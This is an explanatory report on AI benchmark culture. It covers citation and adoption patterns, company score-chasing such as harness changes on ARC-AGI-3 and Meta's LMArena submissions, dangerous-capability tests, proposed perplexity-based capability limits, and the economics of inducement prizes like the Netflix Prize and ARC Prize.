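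Persistence may help partly because a group that makes ten attempts has more chances to set a record than a group that makes one. The study covers only popular benchmarks, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending its results to less popular ones. It can't show whether the same communities would have succeeded on tests they never tried.

### Why researchers choose a test that others already use

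A doctoral student with a new method for answering questions about text needs to publish, and a reviewer with a few hours to spare has to decide whether the method is any good. A new record on a familiar benchmark gives the reviewer a quick and apparently objective answer. Koch and colleagues call such results a form of "scientific capital" that the field uses to rank researchers' contributions. They also cite the complaint that researchers practically need a record to get published, which discourages new ideas that don't yet beat the old ones.

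The student must also show that the method beats earlier methods. An established benchmark already has published scores for them, but on a new one the student has to run them too. If there are five and each takes a week to get working, that is five weeks before the comparison can begin, and a reviewer may still wonder whether the student tuned the earlier methods as carefully as the new one.

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how an ordinary dataset becomes a standard. A team picks a dataset, perhaps just because it is available. If the team's model becomes well known, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that theirs is better. Their papers cite the dataset, and the citations make it look as if the community has vetted it, even if nobody checked it carefully. Someone who builds a better dataset usually still has to report results on the old one, so an early advantage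 can last for years, whatever produced it.

The effort needed to run a benchmark also matters. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models, covering false statements and two kinds of attack. They tried to run the code for each one, which took about two hours on average even when it worked. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. Those benchmarks collected citations significantly faster than benchmarks without available code, while benchmarks whose code needed fixing did not. A direct comparison found no clear difference between benchmarks whose code ran immediately and those whose code needed fixing.

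Neither standard measures of how well the code was written nor the involvement of a company had a significant relationship with citations, but the reputation of the most prominent author did. That author's h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of citations. Prominent researchers may attract attention because of their names or because they make better benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues could not separate the two. They used citations because there is no central record of which benchmarks people run. Citations are a rough substitute, since few of the citing papers in the sample of Ott and colleagues reported results.

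*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) gives more direct evidence about convenience. It reviews research on classifying data in which one category is rare. The KEEL software package offered dozens of such datasets, already divided into training and test portions. KEEL's datasets first appeared in the reviewed studies in 2013, and 67% of the studies since 2021 have used them. The share of studies with fewer than ten real datasets fell from 64% to 4%.

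Advice without a convenient tool had much less effect. A paper with more than 5,000 citations recommends a particular measure of accuracy for this kind of data, but fewer than one study in ten uses it. The review covers only 71 studies in one specialty, but the contrast is large and is based on what researchers did rather than what they cited.

Grading also takes time on every run, and MATH's automatic grader kept that time short. A mathematician who spent three minutes marking each solution would need 250 hours to grade one pass through the test problems. With a program, a team can test a change, keep it if the score rises and try another. Such feedback can attract researchers even without payment. When DARPA introduced regular testing in the 1980s, one participant compared it to being back in first grade, but Orr and Kang report that some laboratories later joined the evaluations without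 DARPA funding.

These incentives help explain why MATH could draw effort despite its reputation for being impossible. It had authors at a leading university, training data and an automatic grader, and any serious improvement would set a record. The incentives don't explain the timing, though, because MATH had all of these advantages during the year before Minerva, when its record hardly moved.

### Which benchmarks developers choose now

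Much of the competition has since moved from academic papers to companies' announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 39% in only one model's announcement.

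A few benchmarks were much more popular than the rest. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, was the most popular and appeared in 47% of the announcements the team analysed. Next were GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A program can grade all three. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 25% of the announcements and the fifteenth in 16%.

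MATH still ranked eleventh overall four years after its release, but its users had changed. It ranked second among developers of fully open-source models and only 24th among developers of closed models, whose weights are not public. MMLU showed the same split, ranking first among the open-source developers and 35th among the closed-model developers. A benchmark's overall ranking can therefore stay high after the developers most likely to set a record have largely stopped using it.

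Authorship of the highlighted benchmarks has also shifted from universities towards companies. Companies employed 44% of authors overall and 49% for benchmarks published in 2025, while universities employed 39% overall and 33% for the 2025 benchmarks. These figures cover only the benchmarks that developers chose to advertise, not tests that appeared only in technical documents or that companies ran privately.

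Known errors don't seem to stop developers from using a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in Baack and colleagues' data came after that report. The criticism may still have slowed adoption, since developers were taking up the benchmark during that year and nobody knows how many would have mentioned it otherwise.

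### Is a popular benchmark an important one?

Researchers can easily treat a popular test as a measure of something much broader. Raji and colleagues say this happened with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Many researchers took success on them as progress towards general visual or language understanding, but convenience strongly influenced what they contained. ImageNet's makers took its categories from 12 branches of an existing English word database. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30 and filtered them partly by licensing, file format and how much room models had to improve.

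Researchers can also spend years on a benchmark whose problem matters to few people outside the field. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. They used these datasets because they were easy to obtain and other researchers were using them.

Shared tests can be more reliable than letting each team test on its own data. In the early 1960s, researchers working on handwriting recognition each used their own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and tried other teams' methods on them. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6%. Highleyman offered copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. He warned that it made an "incomplete" and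 "temporary" standard, but according to Orr and Kang, it became the accepted one.

Some fields still can't say which model is best, even though they concentrate on a few favourite benchmarks, because individual papers choose different combinations. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines 152 papers on general-purpose models for data about the Earth, such as satellite images. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, with an average of only 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. Benchmark use was still concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found in the median field.

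Koch and colleagues worry about concentration but accept that some of it is healthy. Researchers need to spend time on a benchmark to find out whether it measures anything useful, and only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. The Max Planck Institute's essay argues that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. It adds that this is an observation made in hindsight, with little theory to explain why competition worked.

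The value of a popular benchmark depends largely on whether the methods that do best on it are useful elsewhere. ImageNet's categories were arbitrary, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that it made the current deep learning movement possible. Their less encouraging example is chess, which in the 1960s drew AI researchers towards searching deep trees of possible moves, at the expense of other problems and approaches. Both benchmarks attracted a great deal of effort, so nobody could have predicted from their popularity alone which would prove more useful.

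## What AI companies gain from a high score, and when they want a low one

A company gains different things from a benchmark record than a doctoral student does. Forlini (2026) lists several in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Companies use scores to measure their progress and compare themselves with rivals, and a top score can help them win customers and sometimes recruit staff. Investors are another audience, especially if a company plans to go public. Companies put the scores in their announcements, which is good evidence that they want the publicity. The evidence for the other gains is mostly indirect.

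### Launch publicity

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first paragraph of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave three benchmark scores: 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9% on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Only the tables showed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, by 65.0% to 57.2%, and on a combined index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, by 65.7 to 61.2.

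A company can choose which results to emphasise from dozens of tests after seeing its scores. It needs a few impressive numbers, but not a record on any particular benchmark. It probably gains most from a benchmark on which earlier models did badly, since that leaves room for a large improvement.

The press repeated these numbers widely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Axios ran the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* said the benchmarks supported some of this confidence and compared Astra's 99.9% with an average human tester's 48%. The human figure was an estimate OpenAI had published in July, apparently for the public practice games, whereas Astra scored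 99.9% on games that are not public.

A score is better publicity if an outsider measured it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* told readers that the claims about Astra were not just marketing, because the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3 independently of OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement also quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who calls Astra the best model it has tested. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation had earlier presented the results of OpenAI's o3 model with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, at an OpenAI event.

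OpenAI also cared about small differences. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's score on a programming test rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest part of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%. Some changes helped Anthropic, whose models gained a point or two on a medical test.

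Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. The industry calls this "benchmaxxing." OpenAI replied that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said such late changes are common because the model version, the harness and the grading often aren't final until just before launch.

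In one of the changes, OpenAI probably just switched to a better result. The draft it sent to journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and the published version gave it as 99.9%. In ARC Prize's tests at several levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest level and 99.9% at a lower one. A note under OpenAI's tables says that scores are "the maximum at any effort."

### Customers, investors and recruits

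Companies clearly expect customers to notice benchmark scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, advertised its product under the title *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had a particular need to show that Astra was better than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra.

It is less clear how much the scores influence what customers buy. The business customers quoted in OpenAI's announcement mostly talk about their own tests. The trading firm Jane Street and the software company Cognition mention internal benchmarks, and the legal AI company Harvey describes its early testing. OpenAI chose these customers, so they may not be typical. If large customers do run their own tests, a high published score may do more to get a model considered than to get it bought. Small customers without the resources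 to test several models probably rely more on published scores.

The evidence about investors is weaker. Forlini notes that OpenAI may offer shares to the public in 2027 and would like investors to believe it has the best models. That is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show that any investor paid more because of a benchmark. Forlini also gives no examples to support the remark about hiring. A researcher with two job offers might well prefer the laboratory that seems to be ahead, but would also consider pay, computing power and colleagues.

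### Scores as targets inside a company

Companies also use benchmarks to decide what to work on and what to release. According to Forlini, different research teams at OpenAI are responsible for different metrics and report their results to a central team. A team that has to report a number every few months has a reason to want it to rise, even if customers never see it.

A score can also determine which model the public gets. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company often finishes development with several versions of a model, each better at some tasks and worse at others, and that a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can settle the choice between them. For example, if one version writes slightly better legal documents and another is 20 points ahead on a famous ranking, the company may release the second. The ranking has then influenced the product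 even if nobody trained the model to do well on it.

### OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, which runs competitions on its benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026. The benchmark consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out what each action does and what the goal is. The score measures how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with a human baseline. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%.

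In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, but the score was still bad publicity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2%.

Five days later OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it had been puzzled that a model that could solve open mathematical problems and finish a Pokémon game did so badly on simple puzzles. Anthropic's record was probably another motive, given the timing, but OpenAI's account does not mention Opus 5.

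OpenAI found two problems in the official harness, the software that connected Sol to the games. First, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes but had to work out the game again each time. Second, when the history grew longer than 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, so Sol also lost track of what it had done.

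OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old history, used "compaction," in which the model summarises earlier material and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models had played different games. Sol's score came from the public games, played with new settings, while Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's official test, on which Sol had scored 7.8%. The public games were easier for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them with the official harness. If the new settings had raised Sol's official score in the same proportion, it would have reached about 22%, still well below Opus 5's.

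In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000. With the adapter but no reasoning, Astra still scored 96.7%.

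OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in its opening paragraph and explained the harness in a footnote. Its table compared that score with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. That is still a huge improvement, but about 37 of the 92 points between the Astra and Sol scores in OpenAI's table came from changing Astra's harness.

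In July, OpenAI argued that Sol's score of 7.8% badly understated what the model could do. By September it had a successor to Sol, and the same low score made the new model look better. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, a company has less reason to correct a low score once it has a newer model to sell.

### Which setup is fair

OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that it matches how people use its models. OpenAI trains the models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and both ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex, let them do so. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests a model under conditions that OpenAI neither trains it for nor sells it for.

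ARC Prize originally preferred a simple harness because it would make the models' weaknesses easier to see and treat all companies alike. But a simple harness can still favour some models. Deleting private reasoning hurts a model that keeps its insights there more than one that writes good notes. The dispute in July was also partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

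François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. His rule lets companies use general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer, but bars any harness that was designed for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He conceded that different settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought this was acceptable if the settings and costs were clear. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

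The choice of harness can change which company is ahead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores for three newer models. The higher scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness for each entry, but they fit the adapter scores that Faisal reports for the OpenAI and Google models:

| Model | Standard harness | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
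| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's model scores highest with the adapter, and Anthropic's scores highest without it. Google's model nearly ties with Anthropic's in one setup and is 31 points behind in the other. Each company can therefore justify preferring the setup that suits its model. Buyers probably learn more from the adapter scores if they plan to use the same settings. Forecasters mainly need to know which setup will count, since the difference in scores between the two is larger than several months of progress on many benchmarks.

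Nvidia went further than changing two settings and built its own harness, with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of the public games. The model's official score is 30.2%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the official games are different and seem to be harder. Nvidia's result does show that a company can get a very high score from another company's model without retraining it. Companies that sell agent software have a commercial reason to do this, since a good result advertises their software as well as the model.

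By November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, while some other companies' scores remained very low. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark but only 5.8% on the third. The model may be much worse at interactive games, or DeepSeek may have put less work into finding a good setup. ARC Prize's list of scores doesn't show which is the case.

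### Llama 4 and LMArena

ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules for winning, but the ranking originally called Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, depends on people's opinions. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beats whom. If models *i* and *j* have strengths *β*<sub>*i*</sub> and *β*<sub>*j*</sub>, the probability that *i* wins is

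*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*β*<sub>*i*</sub> − *β*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

The site then rescales the strengths into scores, mostly above 1,000. Companies came to value the top place highly. In November 2024, a Google model took it on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google must have been testing several versions at once, since developing a new model in a week is hard.

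In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and heavily promoted its result on this ranking. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental Maverick had reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version was optimised for conversation, and developers couldn't download it. The version they could download ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

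Meta said it experimented with many versions of its models. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental," but had not made clear that the downloadable model would perform differently. LMArena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have explained that it had customised the model for human preference. They changed their policy and added the public version to the ranking. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

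Singh and colleagues found that this was part of a larger effort. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private Meta models on the main ranking, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4. Counting those on a separate ranking for image tasks, Meta had 43. Google had ten on the main ranking, and the team found none from academic laboratories.

The team, led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, had a stake in the findings because Cohere's models compete on the same site. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than they expected.

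### What choosing the best version adds

If a company tests several versions and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even if the versions are identical. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so some versions will score too high by chance. If *N* identical versions have independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ* points, the expected error of the best score is *c*<sub>*N*</sub>*σ*, where *c*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *c*<sub>*N*</sub> is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

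Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, *σ* is about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

The team's simulations suggested larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 from testing 20 in another. In *Our response*, Arena's operators object that the result depended largely on an arbitrary assumption about the spread between versions. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is believable because errors shrink as votes accumulate.

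Singh and colleagues were showing that a company could benefit from chance differences between identical copies by publishing the higher score. The operators also say, correctly, that the two copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores weren't meaningfully different, but this doesn't answer the criticism.

The site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the new votes don't share the luck that inflated the old score. How quickly they reduce the error depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, and every vote has equal weight, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones removes only half of the error. Reducing it to a tenth would take 18,000 new votes. The site's operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The label is useful, but by then the company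 has already launched the model and had its press coverage.

Versions of a model also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score partly selects for a better model. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059. The ranking's operators think it is good if the ranking helps companies find out which version people prefer. Llama 4 was a problem because Meta found a version people preferred and then released a different one.

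The two sides also disagree about access. The operators say that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. They had helped Cohere test nine models that year, more than OpenAI or xAI. Their first response disappointed Willison because it skipped what he saw as the main issue, that companies could hide their worse scores. Equal access would be fairer to small companies, but it would encourage all companies to submit more versions.

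Companies can improve their position more directly by training on the site's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in their training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators rightly object that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the real ranking, but it gives companies a reason to want the data.

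### When a high score is dangerous

A company may advertise a high score even on a benchmark of abilities that could help criminals. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising Astra's 100% on ExploitBench in the same announcement that rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the most serious level in the company's own safety rules. In late 2024, forecasters had given too much weight to the idea that companies would want low scores on Cybench, another such benchmark.

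OpenAI could do this partly because it ran ExploitBench without the safeguards in the version it sold, which refuses to write demonstrations of new attacks. The company also presents the ability as useful to defenders for finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. So it can advertise a very capable model and then explain why customers can't use all of its capabilities.

Safety is also a good reason to try hard on a benchmark of dangerous abilities, because a company that makes little effort may wrongly conclude that its model is harmless. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit on another hacking test, ExploitGym, to measure Astra's full ability, although it says this made little difference. In this case the company has both publicity and safety reasons to seek a high score in testing, and it can restrict the product afterwards.

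Those restrictions can lower a model's score or leave it without one. OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because the models refused most of the questions. Readers can infer very little from this about the models' knowledge of biology or chemistry.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, made its model less capable at hacking. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

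Moonshot had more reason than OpenAI to do this during training, because it planned to let anyone download the model. Once people have a copy, they can remove many safeguards, and the company can't monitor what they do with it. Moonshot may also have hoped that a lower hacking score would reassure governments and customers, but that is a guess. It publicised the lower score, which it probably wouldn't have done with a low score in mathematics.

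### Benchmarks that set limits

Companies would have a much stronger incentive to score low if a high score restricted what they were allowed to build. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on their models' capabilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

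Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *n* tokens and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a company that wanted to stay within the limit would have to keep its model's perplexity from falling too far.

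This has some advantages over an exam. The test needs no human grader, and it gives a continuous measure that doesn't jump when a model learns to solve a particular kind of problem. Inspectors could also use new text each time, which would make contamination less of a concern.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

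A developer could game the score by flattening its model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 every time, for a perplexity of 1.11. If the developer lowers that probability to 0.5 and spreads the rest among the alternatives, the perplexity rises to 2. The correct token is still the most likely one, so a user who always takes the model's first choice will see the same answers. An inspector with full access could probably detect and reverse such a crude change, but companies could find subtler ones.

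A developer can generally lower a capable model's score by training it badly, testing it with a poor harness or stopping it too early, but has no similarly easy way to make a weak model solve hundreds of new and difficult problems. If companies adopted limits of this kind, a halt in reported progress could mean that they had stopped building more capable models, or that they had found ways to keep the measured score within the limit.

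## What prizes do and do not achieve

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. For an AI benchmark, the goal is usually a score on questions the entrants can't see. If nobody reaches it, the sponsor keeps the money. Unlike a funder awarding grants, the sponsor doesn't have to guess who is likely to succeed. The entrants carry the risk, since most of them spend time and computing power and win nothing.

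Many contests combine a large prize for reaching the goal with smaller ones for whoever ranks highest on the closing date. The smaller prizes give people a reason to enter when the goal looks out of reach.

A prize has a known dollar value, unlike publicity or a reviewer's good opinion, so it is possible to estimate how much work it should attract.

### How much work a prize should buy

Economists often start from a model by Gordon Tullock, in which a contest works like a lottery and spending buys tickets. If contestant *i* spends *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and all the contestants together spend *X*, then *i* wins with probability *x*<sub>*i*</sub>/*X*. With a prize of *V*, the contestant's expected profit is

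*V* *x*<sub>*i*</sub>/*X* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>.

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by (*X* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*X*². The contestant should therefore keep spending until *V*(*X* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*X*² = 1, when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize money. If *n* equal contestants all reason this way, *X* is *n* times what each one spends. Solving the equation gives

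spending per contestant = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Seven contestants competing for a $1 million prize would each spend about $122,000, or $857,000 in all. With 1,000 contestants, each would spend only $999, but the total would rise to $999,000.

Contestants spend less if the prize may go unclaimed. If there is a 50% chance that the goal is impossible, whatever anyone spends, the prize is worth $500,000 on average. The seven contestants then spend about $61,000 each, or $429,000 together.

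The formula assumes that contestants are equally able, know how many rivals they have, don't mind risk and care only about the money. It also assumes that they decide how much to spend once, at the same time, and can't get their spending back. Real contests differ from all of these assumptions. If one team has much better methods, for example, its rivals may decide that trying is pointless, and total spending falls.

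Another assumption is that doubling one's spending doubles one's tickets. A more general version gives each contestant *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*r*</sup> tickets, and luck matters more when *r* is lower. Spending is then *r* times its earlier level. This solution holds only if *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1), where the contestants' total spending equals *V*.

The contestants in these models never spend more in total than the prize is worth. If real contestants together spend more than that, some have misjudged their chances or want something besides the money. Misjudgement is plausible, since people who play this game in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the formula predicts.

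Other motives are common. According to *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024), entrants learn new methods, get data that would be expensive to collect, publish papers with the organisers and show their skills to employers. Kaggle, a platform that hosts many AI contests, ranks its users, and some companies sell the expertise of its top-ranked "Grandmasters."

Prize money can be a small part of a contest's cost. Richard and colleagues give the budget of a 2020 contest on power grids that had 300 participants. Preparing the data, the software and the scientific task cost €360,000, while prizes, travel and the conference together cost about €30,000.

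### FERET and the Netflix Prize

A sponsor can instead pay for the work in advance. The US Department of Defense did this with FERET, a face-recognition programme that ran from 1993 to 1997 and cost more than $6.5 million. It funded selected research groups, collected photographs of 1,199 people and tested the groups' programs on pictures it had held back. Researchers used the photographs for years afterwards, and by 2000 the government was testing face-recognition products already on sale. FERET probably contributed to those products, but computers were also getting faster, and nobody knows how far the field would have got without it.

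In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict a hidden set of film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers for entrants to use. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual stars. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, so a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

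More than 40,000 teams registered, and about 5,000 submitted valid predictions. The leading team had cut the error by 8.43% after one year, 9.44% after two and 10.06% when the contest ended in 2009. Another team matched the winning score but submitted it 20 minutes later and won no prize.

The team leading after the first year, from AT&T's research laboratories, won a $50,000 progress prize and reported more than 2,000 hours of work, which comes to less than $25 an hour before expenses. AT&T was already paying their salaries, and by the end of the competition they were among the best-known people in their field, so the prize money was probably not their main reason for entering.

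Netflix put two methods from the first year into its product but never used the full winning system. Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote in 2012 that the additional accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. The company had also moved into streaming, where it could see what people actually watched. The last 1.6 points of improvement, which took two years, were therefore of little use to Netflix. It had picked a round number as the goal before anyone knew which improvements would be useful.

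An unclaimed prize can still draw useful work. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, mention DARPA's self-driving challenge, which academic researchers won. In the first race, in March 2004, no vehicle managed even 8 miles of a desert course about 140 miles long, and the $1 million prize went unclaimed. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and a Stanford team took a $2 million prize.

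### ARC Prize in 2024 and 2025

The original ARC-AGI benchmark, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Small prizes had done little to raise scores on this benchmark. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 contest with $20,000 in prizes produced a top score of 20%. Two more contests followed, each with $100,000 in prizes, and by early 2024 the record was still only 33%.

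Chollet and colleagues blame the field, which they think had stopped making progress towards general intelligence. Lack of effort is another explanation, and their report contains some evidence for it. They estimate that combining all the entries from 2020 would have given a score of 49%. That may be too high, because an entrant with a few guesses per puzzle wouldn't know which program to trust. But it suggests that existing methods could have scored noticeably higher than 33%.

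In June 2024, ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, plus $50,000 for the highest-ranked teams and $75,000 for papers. Over five months, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, and the top score rose to 55.5%, so nobody won the $600,000.

The record rose by 13 points in four years and then by over 22 in five months, so the prize money probably had some effect. However, a team called MindsAI held the record before and after. It had been working since 2023 on test-time training, which means training a model a little further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Its score might well have risen without a larger prize.

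ARC Prize (2024) also knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to the benchmark, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. If those seven start-ups had been the only contestants, under Tullock's formula each would have spent about $73,000 competing for a $600,000 prize, and much less after allowing for the good chance that nobody would win. A start-up that reorganises its work around a benchmark probably spends more than that, and presumably hopes to attract investors or find a method it can sell. However, the start-ups' funding doesn't show how much they spent on the benchmark, and the organisers gave no figures for this.

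ARC Prize paid only entrants who published their code. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so it was ineligible, and a team called the ARChitects won first place with 53.5%. Entries also had to run on a single graphics chip in under 12 hours without internet access. That ruled out the best commercial models, which run on their makers' servers.

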